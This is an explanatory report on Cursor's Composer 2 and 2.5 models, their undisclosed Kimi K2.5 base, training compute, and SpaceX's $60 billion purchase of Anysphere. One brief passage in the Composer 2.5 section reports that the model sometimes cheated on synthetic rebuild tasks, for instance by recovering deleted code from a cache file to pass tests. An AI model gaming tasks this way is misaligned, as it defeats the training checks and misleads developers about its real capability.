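CursorBench is Anysphere's private benchmark, built from its engineers' coding sessions. The requests are short and vague, and the typical solution changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in the SWE-bench tests. Because the tasks are private, the answers are unlikely to be in models' training data, but outsiders can't check the scores.

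Composer 2 beat Kimi by 25 points on CursorBench, 14 on Terminal-Bench and 9 on SWE-bench Multilingual. However, Moonshot itself reported a score of 73.0 for Kimi on SWE-bench Multilingual, almost the same as Composer 2's. Anysphere's training therefore seems to have improved the model most at the kind of work its engineers do in Cursor. Anysphere intended this, and Cassano said the company cared about "software engineering inside Cursor and inside Cursor only".

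Specializing also made the model cheaper to use. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2* prices the model at $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens, a seventh of what Composer 1.5 had cost a month earlier. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $5 and $25, according to The Decoder's *Cursor takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with Composer 2*. The agent's login-form task, with 200,000 input tokens and 10,000 output tokens, would cost $1.25 on Opus 4.6 and 12.5 cents on Composer 2. Composer 2's default was a faster version at three times the standard price, on which the task would cost about 38 cents.

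### The Kimi episode

In its launch post, Anysphere called the model "frontier-level" and credited the model's improvement to the company's "first continued pretraining run". That phrase implied that Anysphere had started from an existing model, but the post did not name it.

Within hours, a developer called Fynn found out. Fynn routed Cursor's traffic through a program that displayed the outgoing requests, and the name of the requested model included "kimi-k2p5-rl". "So composer 2 is just Kimi K2.5 with RL [reinforcement learning]," Fynn wrote on X, in a post that drew 2.6 million views. According to VentureBeat, Composer 1.5 had blocked this kind of inspection. Anysphere soon blocked it for Composer 2 as well.

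Lee Robinson, Anysphere's vice president of developer education, confirmed that the company had built Composer 2 on Kimi. Sanger called it "a miss to not mention the Kimi base", according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026).

It briefly looked as though Anysphere might also have used the model without permission. Several Moonshot employees posted that the company had never approached them for a licence, then deleted the posts, according to DeepakNess, in *Cursor dodged the huge bullet about Kimi K2.5*. People speculated that Anysphere had paid for a licence after being caught. But on 20 March, in a statement reproduced by Willison, Moonshot's official account congratulated Anysphere and said it had access through an authorized commercial partnership with Fireworks AI, a company that hosts models. The employees may not have known about an arrangement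 made through another company.

Kimi's licence allowed commercial use in any case. VentureBeat questioned whether Anysphere had met the licence's requirement to credit Moonshot. Whether that requirement applied would depend on the terms of the Fireworks partnership.

VentureBeat suggested that Anysphere stayed silent because investors had valued it partly as an AI research company and because some government and business customers were wary of Chinese technology. Both reasons are plausible, though neither Sanger nor Robinson gave them.

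Anysphere compared three Chinese models: Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM-5. Kimi scored highest on knowledge of code libraries, answering 83% of questions correctly, while DeepSeek did better on Anysphere's other two tests. Anysphere chose Kimi for its overall strength and because it ran efficiently on the company's systems. There were few alternatives outside China. OpenAI's largest open-weight model used only 5.1 billion parameters per token, about a sixth as many as Kimi, and Google's Gemma 3 models were much smaller than Kimi overall.

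Later in March, Anysphere named Kimi in its technical report and in a post by Rush, *A technical report on Composer 2*, which thanked the team behind Kimi. In November 2026, after the sale to SpaceX, two US House committees reported on Chinese AI models in American companies. Anysphere had told the committees it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk, according to *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* (Faisal, 2026).

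### What "a quarter of the compute" means

Robinson also said that only about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 had gone into the Kimi base, and the rest into Anysphere's own training.

If so, Anysphere used three times as much compute on Composer 2 as Moonshot had used on Kimi, which means it did more than rename another company's model. The higher benchmark scores also show that the extra training had an effect.

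But the figure measures effort, so it doesn't show that Anysphere supplied three quarters of the model's ability. Before Anysphere trained it, Kimi could already read English, write in many programming languages and use tools, and it scored 65.1 on SWE-bench Multilingual. Reinforcement learning needs a starting point like that, because a model that never solves a task has no successes to learn from.

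Robinson's figure is also hard to check, because the technical report gives no totals for compute and the figure depends on what Anysphere counted. Reinforcement learning uses compute both to run the model's attempts and to update the model. Some of the work ran at lower numerical precision, which makes each operation cheaper, so three quarters of the operations could have made up less than three quarters of the cost.

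### Composer 2.5

Anysphere released Composer 2.5 on 18 May 2026, a month before it signed the merger agreement. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* names Kimi K2.5 as the base model. This time Anysphere's own training made up 85% of the compute, according to The Decoder.

One addition helped the model learn from individual mistakes in a session that might run to hundreds of thousands of tokens but received only a single score. If the agent calls a tool that doesn't exist and then recovers, the mistake barely affects that score. Anysphere inserted a hint at the point of the mistake, such as a list of the available tools, and recorded how the hint changed the model's predictions. It then trained the model to make the improved predictions without the hint.

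Anysphere also used 25 times as many artificial tasks as it had for Composer 2. In one type, an agent removes a feature from a working program, and the model has to rebuild it so that the program's tests pass. The model sometimes cheated. In one case, it recovered deleted code from a leftover cache file.

Composer 2.5 scored 79.8% on SWE-bench Multilingual, six points more than its predecessor. On a newer version of CursorBench, it scored 63.2%, about level with Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and cost under a dollar per task, while some rivals cost up to $11. The outside testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it third on its index of coding agents and second on cost per task, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

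The standard price stayed the same, but the price of the default fast version doubled to $3 and $15. At those rates, the login form would cost 75 cents.

### Why start from scratch, and why it takes so much compute

Cassano said Anysphere had started with an existing base model because learning to pretrain its own would have delayed a useful model for a long time. He hoped the next Composer would be "our own model". Anysphere could then choose the model's size and design, and would no longer depend on what Moonshot or another company chose to release.

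Adapting a model usually costs far less than making one, because someone else has already paid for the pretraining. A common rule of thumb is that pretraining takes six arithmetic operations per active parameter for every token of text, so doubling both the number of active parameters and the amount of text quadruples the compute.

One outside estimate, from elie (2026) in *cursor is at frontier scale, both in terms of performance and compute*, is that Composer 2.5's compute budget could have pretrained a model with 200 billion active parameters on about 56 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb, that is nearly 7 × 10²⁵ operations. Anysphere said in May that its next model, which it was training from scratch with SpaceX's AI unit, would use ten times as much total compute, which by this estimate is about 7 × 10²⁶ operations.

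Anysphere's percentages allow a comparison that doesn't rely on elie's estimate. This table takes the compute behind Kimi K2.5 as one unit.

| Model | Already in the base | Anysphere's training | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Composer 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Composer 2.5 | 1 | 5.7 | 6.7 |
| Next model, from scratch | 0 | 67, shared with SpaceX | 67 |

Repeating Moonshot's work on the base model would have raised the compute Anysphere needed for Composer 2 from three units to four. So training its own base explains little of the jump to 67 units, and most of it comes from Anysphere's plan for a much larger model. A larger model also needs more compute for reinforcement learning, because it uses more on each attempt at a task.

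Anysphere said in April that each increase in compute had given it a meaningfully better model. Its benchmarks support this, though the gains varied a lot. The twentyfold increase in reinforcement learning for Composer 1.5 added six points on CursorBench. Composer 2 added another 17, which Anysphere attributed mainly to the extra pretraining.

### The compute Anysphere had

Comparing Anysphere with the big AI laboratories, Cassano said, "We have tens of thousands of GPUs, not millions." He and Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks AI, who worked with him on the project, described Anysphere as making the most of scarce hardware.

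Anysphere had to update Composer 2's parameters on one tightly connected cluster, and large clusters were hard to find. Dzhulgakov said that one twice the size would have been significantly harder to get. The model's practice attempts could run elsewhere, so Anysphere spread them over smaller clusters around the world and sent each one the changes to the model every few minutes. When few people were using Composer 1.5, Anysphere also borrowed GPUs that served that model to customers.

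These arrangements suited reinforcement learning, much of which consists of separate attempts. They would have helped less with pretraining, which runs almost entirely on the large, connected clusters that Anysphere struggled to find. AI companies with leading models were also constantly looking for capacity, as Peers pointed out in *Elon Musk’s xAI Is Becoming a Cloud Firm*, so Anysphere had to compete with them for it.

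In its April post on Cursor's website, Anysphere said it had wanted to push its training much further but had been "bottlenecked by compute". The company was announcing its partnership with SpaceX, so it had good reason to stress what SpaceX could offer, but Cassano's account of the search for clusters supports the claim.

SpaceX said its AI unit had the equivalent of a million H100s, Nvidia's best chip until 2024. Anysphere trained Composer 2 partly on newer and faster B300s, so its tens of thousands of GPUs were more powerful than the same number of H100s. SpaceX still had far more computing power, although it also needed some for Grok.

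Shortly before SpaceX announced the deal on 21 April, Kay wrote in *Sources*, a Business Insider report, that xAI planned to let Anysphere train Composer 2.5 on tens of thousands of its GPUs. SiliconANGLE (2026) dates that report to the previous week. Kay described a plan, so the report isn't evidence that Anysphere had been renting from xAI earlier in the year. In May, Anysphere didn't say where it had trained Composer 2.5, and it mentioned SpaceX's hardware only in connection with the larger model to come. If the plan went ahead, it could have doubled the number of GPUs Anysphere had for training.

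## What did the agreements of April and June 2026 provide?

On 19 April 2026 SpaceX and Anysphere signed two contracts. The compute agreement set up joint work on AI models. The option agreement let SpaceX either buy Anysphere for $60 billion in shares or pay it $10 billion instead. SpaceX chose to buy, and the companies signed a binding merger agreement on 16 June. The price stayed at $60 billion, but SpaceX's shares fell between June and the closing on 14 August, so it had to give many more shares than it would have in June.

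### The April contracts

The companies appear to have moved quickly, judging by dates in the merger agreement attached to SpaceX's *Form 8-K* (2026). They signed a non-disclosure agreement on 6 April. The merger agreement's sample share calculation assumes a closing date of 10 April, so they may have been discussing terms within days. They signed the two contracts less than two weeks after the non-disclosure agreement, while Anysphere was still negotiating its next funding round.

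Under the compute agreement, SpaceX supplied GPU clusters. Anysphere contributed staff, datasets, technical documentation, workflows, prompts and code, according to Nordqvist (2026) in *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value*. The work was meant to improve SpaceX's existing models, including Grok, and might extend to new models developed jointly by the two companies.

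The option agreement gave SpaceX a call option, the right to buy Anysphere at an agreed price within a set period. SpaceX alone could decide whether to use it, subject to approval by its board. Anysphere had no right to make SpaceX buy, and it accepted limits on dealing with other bidders.

SpaceX's description of the option in its prospectus does not make the purchase conditional on the joint work, so SpaceX could buy Anysphere or decline to, whatever the results. Granda, the PitchBook analyst, instead presented the purchase as depending on a training run, with success triggering it and failure ending it. SpaceX exercised the option two months before the release of Grok 4.6, which Anysphere later called an early example of the joint work.

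### Where the $10 billion came from

SpaceX said on 21 April that if it did not buy Anysphere, it would pay $10 billion for the companies' joint work, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX secures option to buy AI coding startup Cursor for $60B*.

According to the prospectus, the $10 billion was made up of two fees. SpaceX would owe $1.5 billion for ending the option agreement, and the compute agreement added a "deferred services fee" of $8.5 billion. Both became payable if SpaceX ended the option agreement, or if Anysphere ended it because of a serious breach by SpaceX.

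| Outcome under the April contracts | SpaceX | Anysphere |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SpaceX buys the company | Issues shares for a $60 billion company and pays no fee | Becomes a subsidiary, and its shareholders receive SpaceX shares |
| SpaceX ends the option | Pays $10 billion | Stays independent and receives $10 billion |
| SpaceX breaches the option agreement and Anysphere ends it | Pays $10 billion | Stays independent and receives $10 billion |

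SpaceX's summary doesn't cover what would happen if it let the option expire, but the public announcement implies SpaceX would still owe the $10 billion.

In practice, the whole $10 billion was a penalty for walking away, although 85% of it was called a services fee. The amount depended on how the deal ended, not on how much work Anysphere had done. If SpaceX bought the company, it owed no fee. The merger agreement later set a total of $4 billion if antitrust authorities blocked the sale, again with 85% counted as payment for services. The services part would then have been $3.4 billion instead of $8.5 billion for the same work.

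The $10 billion was nearly 17% of the $60 billion purchase price. The $1.5 billion alone was 2.5%, a fairly ordinary size for a break-up fee. The $10 billion was also almost four times the $2.7 billion in cash that Anysphere held at the end of January. If SpaceX had dropped the purchase, Anysphere would have had far more money than the abandoned funding round could have raised.

SpaceX could pay the fees in shares until it completed its stock market listing, and after that only in cash. At the end of March it had $23.7 billion in cash and marketable securities, so a $10 billion payment would have used more than 40% of that. The fee became much easier to afford after the listing, which raised about $85.7 billion, according to SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026).

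### Why could SpaceX sign so early?

According to the prospectus, SpaceX had 30 days to exercise the option, starting seven trading days after it completed its share sale or on 30 September, whichever came first. The period would therefore end by 30 October at the latest, although The Next Web reported that SpaceX had until the end of the year.

SpaceX completed the share sale on 15 June. The seventh trading day after the sale was 25 June, allowing for a market holiday on 19 June, so the option period should have run from about 25 June to 25 July. But the merger agreement, signed on 16 June, records that SpaceX had exercised the option before that date. *Kirkland Advises Cursor on $60 Billion Acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), from Anysphere's lawyers, Kirkland & Ellis, confirms that SpaceX announced the exercise on 16 June.

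The merger agreement doesn't explain the early date, stating only that SpaceX exercised the option "pursuant to the terms of the Option Agreement". The prospectus describes what that agreement "generally provides", so the full contract may contain exceptions. Either it allowed an earlier exercise or the two companies agreed to one. Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Pounces on $60 Billion Cursor Takeover Days After IPO* (2026) describes the period as the 30 days following SpaceX's debut, with no seven-day wait. That may reflect a change to the terms or a simplification.

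The companies could sign so soon because they had done most of the drafting in April. Both sides' disclosure schedules, which list exceptions to their promises about their businesses, have the same date as the option agreement. The merger agreement also still includes terms for the case where SpaceX had not yet listed its shares, although it had done so by 16 June.

Signing early let the companies start the antitrust process at least nine days sooner. It did not change the price formula, which used SpaceX's share price just before closing.

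### From signing to closing

SpaceX bought Anysphere through a subsidiary called X67 Inc., which it used to carry out the merger. Bret Johnsen, SpaceX's chief financial officer, signed for both SpaceX and X67, and Truell signed for Anysphere. The sale then went through these steps:

1. **Shareholders approve.** Anysphere had 48 hours to deliver written approval from holders of a majority of its votes, or SpaceX could cancel. Anysphere had started collecting support in April, when it asked certain shareholders to sign agreements backing a sale. With enough consents from the founders' side and from investors, it could also use an existing agreement among shareholders to bring the others along.
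2. **Regulators review the sale.** Each company had 20 business days to notify the US antitrust authorities. They also needed clearance in other countries on a list that SpaceX did not publish.
3. **X67 merges into Anysphere.** The companies file a certificate in Delaware, where both X67 and Anysphere are registered. X67 disappears, and Anysphere survives with SpaceX as its only shareholder.
4. **Shares convert.** At the same moment, each Anysphere share becomes a right to receive a certain number of SpaceX shares.
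5. **Holders collect.** An exchange agent, a financial institution that SpaceX appoints, delivers the new shares once holders return their paperwork. It pays cash only for fractions of a share.

X67 merged into Anysphere, so Anysphere survived as a legal entity. It could generally keep its contracts with customers, landlords and suppliers without transferring each one, though some contracts let the other party end them when a company changes owner.

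Shareholders who opposed the sale could refuse the SpaceX shares and ask a Delaware court to set a fair cash value for their holdings. Anysphere had to send the remaining shareholders a form for giving up that right.

SpaceX completed the purchase on 14 August, 59 days after signing. Regulatory clearances came on schedule, according to Crowdfund Insider's *SpaceX Completes Acquisition of Cursor, Advancing AI Compute Strategy*. The US waiting period for a merger like this is normally 30 days, and the filing deadline fell in mid-July. The August closing therefore appears to have followed an ordinary review rather than a full investigation, which brings months of extra questions.

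### What could have stopped the sale

From 16 June, SpaceX was no longer free to choose whether to buy Anysphere. If SpaceX broke the contract or refused to close once the conditions were met, Anysphere could cancel and collect $10 billion in cash, or ask a Texas court to order SpaceX to complete the purchase. Anysphere could pursue both remedies but receive only one. It could not collect the $10 billion if it had committed certain serious breaches of the compute agreement.

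SpaceX owed $4 billion if antitrust law was the only obstacle to closing. The original deadline for closing was 13 March 2027, 270 days after signing. Extensions for antitrust delays could have pushed it to 9 September 2027.

SpaceX could refuse to close if Anysphere suffered a "material adverse effect", meaning serious harm to its business, finances or results. But the contract excluded several kinds of harm, including any caused by the announcement of the sale, such as damage to relationships with customers, suppliers and "model partners".

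That exclusion mattered because Windsurf had lost most of its access to Claude after reports that OpenAI would buy it. If Anthropic or OpenAI had cut off Anysphere after the signing because SpaceX was buying it, SpaceX could not have used the resulting damage as grounds to withdraw.

Anysphere had less freedom to withdraw from the sale. It could not cancel it to accept a better offer, or discuss one. If another company approached it, Anysphere had to give SpaceX the bidder's name and terms within 48 hours. The ban covered sales of 10% or more of any class of Anysphere's shares. Startups usually create a new class for each funding round, so the ban probably ruled out an ordinary round as well.

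Anysphere also accepted limits on how it ran its business until the sale closed. For example, it generally needed SpaceX's consent to hire anyone with a base salary above $500,000, dismiss anyone earning more than $300,000 or take on an office lease costing more than $500,000 a year.

### Dividing up the $60 billion

The merger agreement fixed Anysphere's value in dollars and left the number of SpaceX shares open. The calculation has two steps:

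- **Value of one Anysphere share:** $60 billion divided by Anysphere's fully diluted share count, which includes the shares staff could receive through options and stock units.
- **SpaceX shares for each Anysphere share:** that value divided by SpaceX's average closing price over the last seven trading days before closing, with busier days counting for more.

An option is a right to buy shares at a set price, and a stock unit is a promise of shares, usually on condition that the employee stays. A vested share is one the employee has already earned.

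According to the merger agreement, Anysphere had about 47.1 million shares, including options and stock units, on 18 April, the day before the companies signed the option agreement. At the $60 billion sale price, each share is worth about $1,275.

| Holding on 18 April 2026 | Shares | Portion of total | Value at $60 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seed investors' shares | 5.2 million | 11.2% | $6.7 billion |
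| Series A | 5.1 million | 10.8% | $6.5 billion |
| Series B | 1.5 million | 3.2% | $1.9 billion |
| Series C | 3.8 million | 8.2% | $4.9 billion |
| Series D | 3.7 million | 7.9% | $4.7 billion |
| Common shares | 20.8 million | 44.2% | $26.5 billion |
| Staff options | 5.1 million | 10.7% | $6.4 billion |
| Staff stock units | 1.8 million | 3.8% | $2.3 billion |

These share counts can be used to check the earlier estimates of investors' returns, which relied on reported valuations. If Series A investors paid $60 million for their 5.1 million shares, $1 million invested then was worth about $108 million at SpaceX's price. The earlier estimate was $109 million, with an assumed allowance for shares given to staff and others.

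The seed investors still owned a surprisingly large share of the company. Anysphere had raised only about $11 million by the time it announced the seed round, and the seed shares were worth roughly 600 times that amount. Those shares are part of the half of the company that the earlier estimates left to employees, early backers and everyone else.

The common shares include 11.8 million Class B shares, a quarter of the company. If the four founders held all of them, which is only a guess, their stakes were worth about $3.8 billion on average, well above the Forbes estimate of $2.7 billion each.

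The formula counted every option as a full share, even though its holder still had to pay to exercise it, and did not add those payments to the $60 billion before dividing it. This slightly lowered the value of every Anysphere share and favoured SpaceX, which would receive the payments later.

### How many shares SpaceX gave up

At SpaceX's public offering price of $135, $60 billion equaled about 444 million shares. Barchart reported that the stock was trading at roughly $201 before the market opened on 16 June. At that price, the purchase would have required about 299 million shares.

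The shares later fell from that level. When SpaceX published its second-quarter results on 4 August, it still expected to complete the purchase in the third quarter, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The seven trading days that set the price for Anysphere ran from 5 to 13 August.

At closing, Anysphere's shareholders received rights to 389,289,254 SpaceX shares. The $60 billion price also covered staff awards, so dividing it by that number, which gives about $154, overstates the average price per share. Nordqvist gives the numbers for those awards from SpaceX's closing filing, and adding them to the share count gives a much better estimate.

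| What SpaceX provided | SpaceX shares | Value at the estimated price |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shares for Anysphere's shareholders | 389.3 million | $50.3 billion |
| Shares for vested stock units, before tax | 1.8 million | $0.2 billion |
| Replacement stock units, not yet vested | 29.1 million | $3.8 billion |
| Replacement options | 44.4 million | $5.7 billion |
| Total | About 465 million | $60 billion |

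Dividing $60 billion by the total of 464.5 million shares gives an average price of about $129 a share. This estimate assumes that the 389 million includes restricted shares, which staff already hold but could lose if they leave. If SpaceX counted all of those separately, the average could have been as low as about $122. Both figures are below the $135 a share that buyers had paid in the public offering two months earlier.

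The fall in SpaceX's share price therefore diluted its existing shareholders further, while Anysphere's shareholders were protected from the fall until closing. At $129 a share, SpaceX had to provide about 56% more shares and awards than it would have at $201. The formula set no upper or lower limit on the number.

Even so, the purchase was small relative to SpaceX. Nordqvist calculates that the 391 million shares for Anysphere's stock and vested units equalled about 3% of SpaceX's 13.18 billion shares. Including the unvested units and options raises that to 3.5%. All the shares were Class A, the kind SpaceX had sold to the public, so the purchase did not threaten Musk's control.

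SpaceX may also issue less than $60 billion in shares. It committed about $50.5 billion to shareholders and holders of vested units at closing. The other $9.5 billion was in awards that some employees will lose by leaving, and in options whose holders must pay SpaceX to exercise them.

### When shareholders could sell

Anysphere's shareholders were exposed to SpaceX's share price as soon as the sale closed, but not all of them could sell immediately. SpaceX issued the shares without registering them for public sale. US rules generally require holders of such shares to wait six months, here until mid-February 2027, unless the company registers the shares for resale sooner. The merger agreement briefly mentions a "Resale Registration Statement", which suggests that the companies had considered such a registration.

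Shareholders also had to accept a lock-up, a period during which they agreed not to sell their shares. SpaceX omitted the form stating the lock-up's length from the published contract, which may be why Newcomer found the position unclear in August.

Being paid in shares had a tax advantage for Anysphere's shareholders. The companies designed the merger to qualify as a "reorganization" under US tax law, in which shareholders generally owe no tax on the exchange until they sell their new shares. Otherwise, someone who had bought Anysphere shares at a few dollars each could have faced a large tax bill while holding stock that they couldn't yet sell.

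### Terms for Anysphere's staff

Employees' unvested stock units became SpaceX stock units on the same vesting schedule, and their options became options on SpaceX shares. Based on the April share count and the estimated price of $129, each Anysphere share converted into about 9.9 SpaceX shares. An employee with 100 options at a hypothetical exercise price of $200 would have received about 987 SpaceX options at a little over $20 each. Exercising them all would still have cost about $20,000.

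SpaceX promised to keep each employee's combined salary and target cash bonus at least as high as before for a year, or until the employee left, if that was sooner. It also promised severance pay that was no worse and other benefits that were broadly comparable. The promise did not cover new share grants, which can be worth more than salary at a startup.

Some important employees had to accept tougher terms in "revest agreements", which normally put shares that a person already owns back under a vesting schedule, so that they must stay to keep them. Anysphere's key shareholders had signed before 16 June, and the company had to try to get signatures from others on a list before closing. SpaceX did not publish the names or the length of the schedule, though the founders still at the company were obvious candidates.

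Employees with unvested awards also received some protection if they lost their jobs, on terms that SpaceX did not disclose. The contract expressly left SpaceX free to dismiss employees after the sale.

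## Why did SpaceX want Anysphere, and was $60 billion a high price?

SpaceX had huge AI computing centres but few programmers paying for its models, and Anysphere had many programmers as customers. The $60 billion price was 15 to 20 times Anysphere's annualized revenue. That was a lower multiple than investors had paid seven months earlier, but still high for a company that barely covered the cost of serving its customers.

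### What SpaceX said it was buying

SpaceX said on 21 April that it and Cursor would create "the world's best coding and knowledge work AI" (quoted in Granda). It also praised Cursor's "distribution to expert software engineers" (WTOP, 2026). Combining Cursor with Colossus, SpaceX's AI supercomputer, would let the companies build "the world's most useful models", according to Daily Sabah's *Fresh off IPO, SpaceX to buy AI coding platform Cursor for $60B*.

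SpaceX said in its prospectus that it wanted to own the computing centres, the models and the programs in which people use the models. Cursor would put Grok in front of programmers while they worked. It would also bring steady demand for inference, the running of a trained model for users.

Distribution was the strongest of these reasons. Figures in Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* suggest that advertising on X brought in about 60% of the AI unit's 2025 revenue, and that everything else, including Grok subscriptions, brought in about $1.25 billion. By June 2026, Anysphere was selling to businesses at a rate of roughly $2.6 billion a year, according to company data in Reuters' *SpaceX locks in $60 billion Cursor deal to close gap with rivals* (Soni and Sophia, 2026).

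Those business customers also mattered to SpaceX's pitch to investors. SpaceX put its potential market at $28.5 trillion a year, of which $22.7 trillion was AI applications for businesses. Such estimates are close to meaningless as forecasts, but a company that makes them needs to show investors that it has some business customers.

SpaceX also wanted data on how programmers work, such as their prompts, corrections and decisions about how to structure a program. It expected this data to improve Grok. Code is good training material because a computer can check much of it by running tests.

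However, Anysphere was already contributing datasets, prompts and code under the compute agreement, so SpaceX didn't have to buy the company to start using them. Buying it made the access permanent and kept the data from competitors. The gains Anysphere had reported from training Composer on users' reactions were also modest.

In June SpaceX added little to these reasons. It said it had been training a model with Anysphere for several months and would soon release it in both Cursor and Grok Build (Nusca, 2026, *SpaceX will officially acquire Cursor for $60 billion*).

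### An AI unit that lost two dollars for each one it earned

The prospectus gives results for the AI unit, including X, up to March 2026. For the next quarter, SiliconANGLE reports the operating loss, and Fortune (2026) reports the capital spending, mostly on data centres and chips.

| Period | Revenue | Operating loss | Capital spending |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | $3.2 billion | $6.4 billion | $12.7 billion |
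| January to March 2026 | $0.8 billion | $2.5 billion | $7.7 billion |
| April to June 2026 | $2.6 billion | $1.3 billion | $15.8 billion |

The AI unit lost about $2 for every dollar of revenue in 2025 and about $3 in early 2026. OpenAI, with four times the revenue, lost $1.60 per dollar in 2025, according to Nusca's figures. Starlink's 2025 operating profit of $4.4 billion did not cover the AI unit's loss.

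This spending had not produced a leading coding model. In an interview for *SpaceX’ surging stock paid for the $60 billion Cursor acquisition* (Lazarus, 2026), Tammy Madsen, a business professor at Santa Clara University, said Grok was "not performing as well as the other tools." Several of xAI's founders had left, and Granda thought their departures and the reorganization that followed had disrupted the unit at a critical time.

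Granda called the April deal a clear admission that xAI was far behind. He argued that if xAI's models had been competitive, SpaceX would not have needed to pay an outside team at least $10 billion to train coding models on SpaceX's own hardware. That seems right, but xAI's weakness was also a reason for SpaceX to buy Anysphere.

### Anthropic rents Colossus

In May 2026, a month after promising GPUs to Anysphere, SpaceX agreed to rent about 325,000 GPUs to Anthropic. Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a lower fee in May and June 2026 while SpaceX brought the capacity online. The full rate comes to $15 billion a year, nearly five times the AI unit's revenue in 2025.

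Anthropic had promised to pay for only about six months, rather than three years, because either company could end the contract with 90 days' notice after the first three months.

From April to June, one customer, apparently Anthropic, already provided 19.5% of SpaceX's revenue, according to The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030*. SpaceX's revenue for the quarter was $7.81 billion, so this customer paid about $1.5 billion, equal to around 60% of the AI unit's revenue.

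SpaceX said it still had enough capacity for its own models, which means it could spare 325,000 GPUs. Asplund counts more than 700,000 coming online across the Colossus sites, so Anthropic may have rented nearly half of them. In an article on the filing that draws on PitchBook research, Morningstar called the contract "monetizing dormant capacity" and argued that SpaceX would hardly rent Grok's servers to a direct competitor if Grok were its real advantage.

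But the GPUs that SpaceX rented out weren't necessarily idle. SpaceX may have decided that Anthropic's money was worth more than faster progress on Grok. In either case, SpaceX had more chips than good uses for them, and Anysphere didn't have enough.

According to the same article, the rent would repay SpaceX's investment in AI infrastructure in less than a month. That estimate assumes a construction cost of $2.7 million per megawatt, which almost certainly excludes the GPUs. The AI unit's capital spending from January 2025 to March 2026 was $20.4 billion, or more than 16 months of Anthropic's rent.

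The contract also weakens SpaceX's argument that Cursor would provide work for its computing centres. Anthropic was paying about $3,850 a month per GPU. At that price, SpaceX would give up $2.3 billion a year in rent if it reserved 50,000 GPUs for Anysphere. In June, Anysphere was spending at a rate of a little under $4 billion a year to serve its customers, assuming its gross margin was still slightly positive. Even if all that work moved to Colossus, it would replace only about a quarter of Anthropic's rent.

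Finding a use for Colossus was therefore a better reason for the deal in April, when SpaceX signed the option, than in June, when it exercised the option. By June, SpaceX had also leased capacity to Google, and Soni and Sophia put the two contracts at about $26 billion a year combined. Cursor still had an advantage over a leasing customer because it couldn't leave with 90 days' notice. The short notice period also let SpaceX take the GPUs back. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, thought SpaceX might do so if enough people used Grok and Cursor, but he expected the leases to continue for the foreseeable future.

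The leases improved SpaceX's accounts far more than Cursor did. Gerut reports an operating profit of $2.79 billion for July to September, including $2.37 billion from Starlink's segment. That leaves $420 million for the rocket business and the AI unit together. The rocket business had lost money in each of the previous two quarters, so the AI unit probably made a profit.

### The price as a multiple of revenue

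Investors often value fast-growing companies by dividing the price by annualized revenue. For Anysphere, the result depends heavily on which revenue figure they use.

| Price | Annualized revenue | Multiple |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Series D, November 2025: $29.3 billion | $1 billion | 29 |
| Abandoned round, April 2026: $50 billion | $2 billion | 25 |
| Sale: $60 billion | $2 billion, used by Granda in April | 30 |
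| Sale: $60 billion | $3 billion, reported in May | 20 |
| Sale: $60 billion | $4 billion, reported in June | 15 |

The multiple of 30 is too high even for April, because the $2 billion revenue figure dates from about February. Reports in June that gave revenue of $2.6 billion implied a multiple of 23, but according to company data given to Reuters, that amount covered only sales to businesses. The best multiple for June is therefore 15, or 20 for anyone who doubts the $4 billion revenue figure.

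SpaceX paid about twice the Series D price for a company with three or four times the revenue it had then. The lower multiple of revenue is more striking because buyers usually pay extra for control.

Anysphere was not expensive by the standards of Musk's own companies. SpaceX had bought xAI in February 2026 at a valuation of $250 billion, or 78 times xAI's 2025 revenue. On 16 June SpaceX itself traded at about 141 times its 2025 revenue, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX rally continues, expanding sky-high valuations* (2026). Anysphere's 2025 revenue was probably $540 million, so its sale price was about 111 times revenue, between the multiples for xAI and SpaceX.

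SpaceX is an odd company to compare with, though. Using Morningstar's forecast for 2026, its multiple was nearly 78, while the chip designer Broadcom's was below 26 and Amazon's was about 3. Broadcom and Amazon are both profitable, so their investors get far more profit for each dollar of revenue they pay for.

The main problem with judging the price by revenue is Anysphere's thin margins. At a typical software company's gross margin of about 75%, 15 times revenue is 20 times gross profit. If Anysphere's margin was 5%, which is only a guess at what "slightly positive" meant, SpaceX paid 300 times gross profit. The price makes sense only if Anysphere keeps growing and cheaper models raise its margin a lot.

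SpaceX also got Anysphere's cash. At the end of January, Anysphere had $2.7 billion in cash, $3.1 billion in total assets and about $550 million in liabilities, according to *SpaceX's IPO filing is full of surprises* (Garfinkle, 2026). Subtracting the cash lowers the price to $57.3 billion, or about 14 times June's revenue instead of 15, though Anysphere had probably spent some of the cash by August.

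A larger adjustment comes from the April contracts. Under them, SpaceX had to choose in June between paying $60 billion in shares for Anysphere and paying $10 billion for the joint work alone. Buying the company therefore cost an extra $50 billion, or 12.5 times its annualized revenue. This makes exercising the option easier to defend, but not agreeing to a fee as large as $10 billion in the first place.

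### The case against

Granda set out the critics' case two days after the April announcement, in a note subtitled "$60 Billion More Reasons to Question the AI Thesis". He mainly objected that xAI kept absorbing money with no clear way to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic. In 2025, xAI had spent about $13 billion on chips and data centres. After the merger, SpaceX paid off about $17.5 billion of debt at more than face value. Now it was committing at least another $10 billion to Cursor.

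He thought investors should ask how much more xAI would need and whether the money would do more good elsewhere. He suggested bringing the Starship rocket into commercial service, expanding Starlink and building up its consumer service, because those businesses had proven demand and he could see how they would make money.

According to the prospectus, SpaceX's rocket and Starlink businesses had capital spending of $8 billion in 2025. The $60 billion price of Anysphere would have covered seven and a half years of spending at that rate, and it was 20 times what SpaceX spent in 2025 on research and development for its next generation of Starship.

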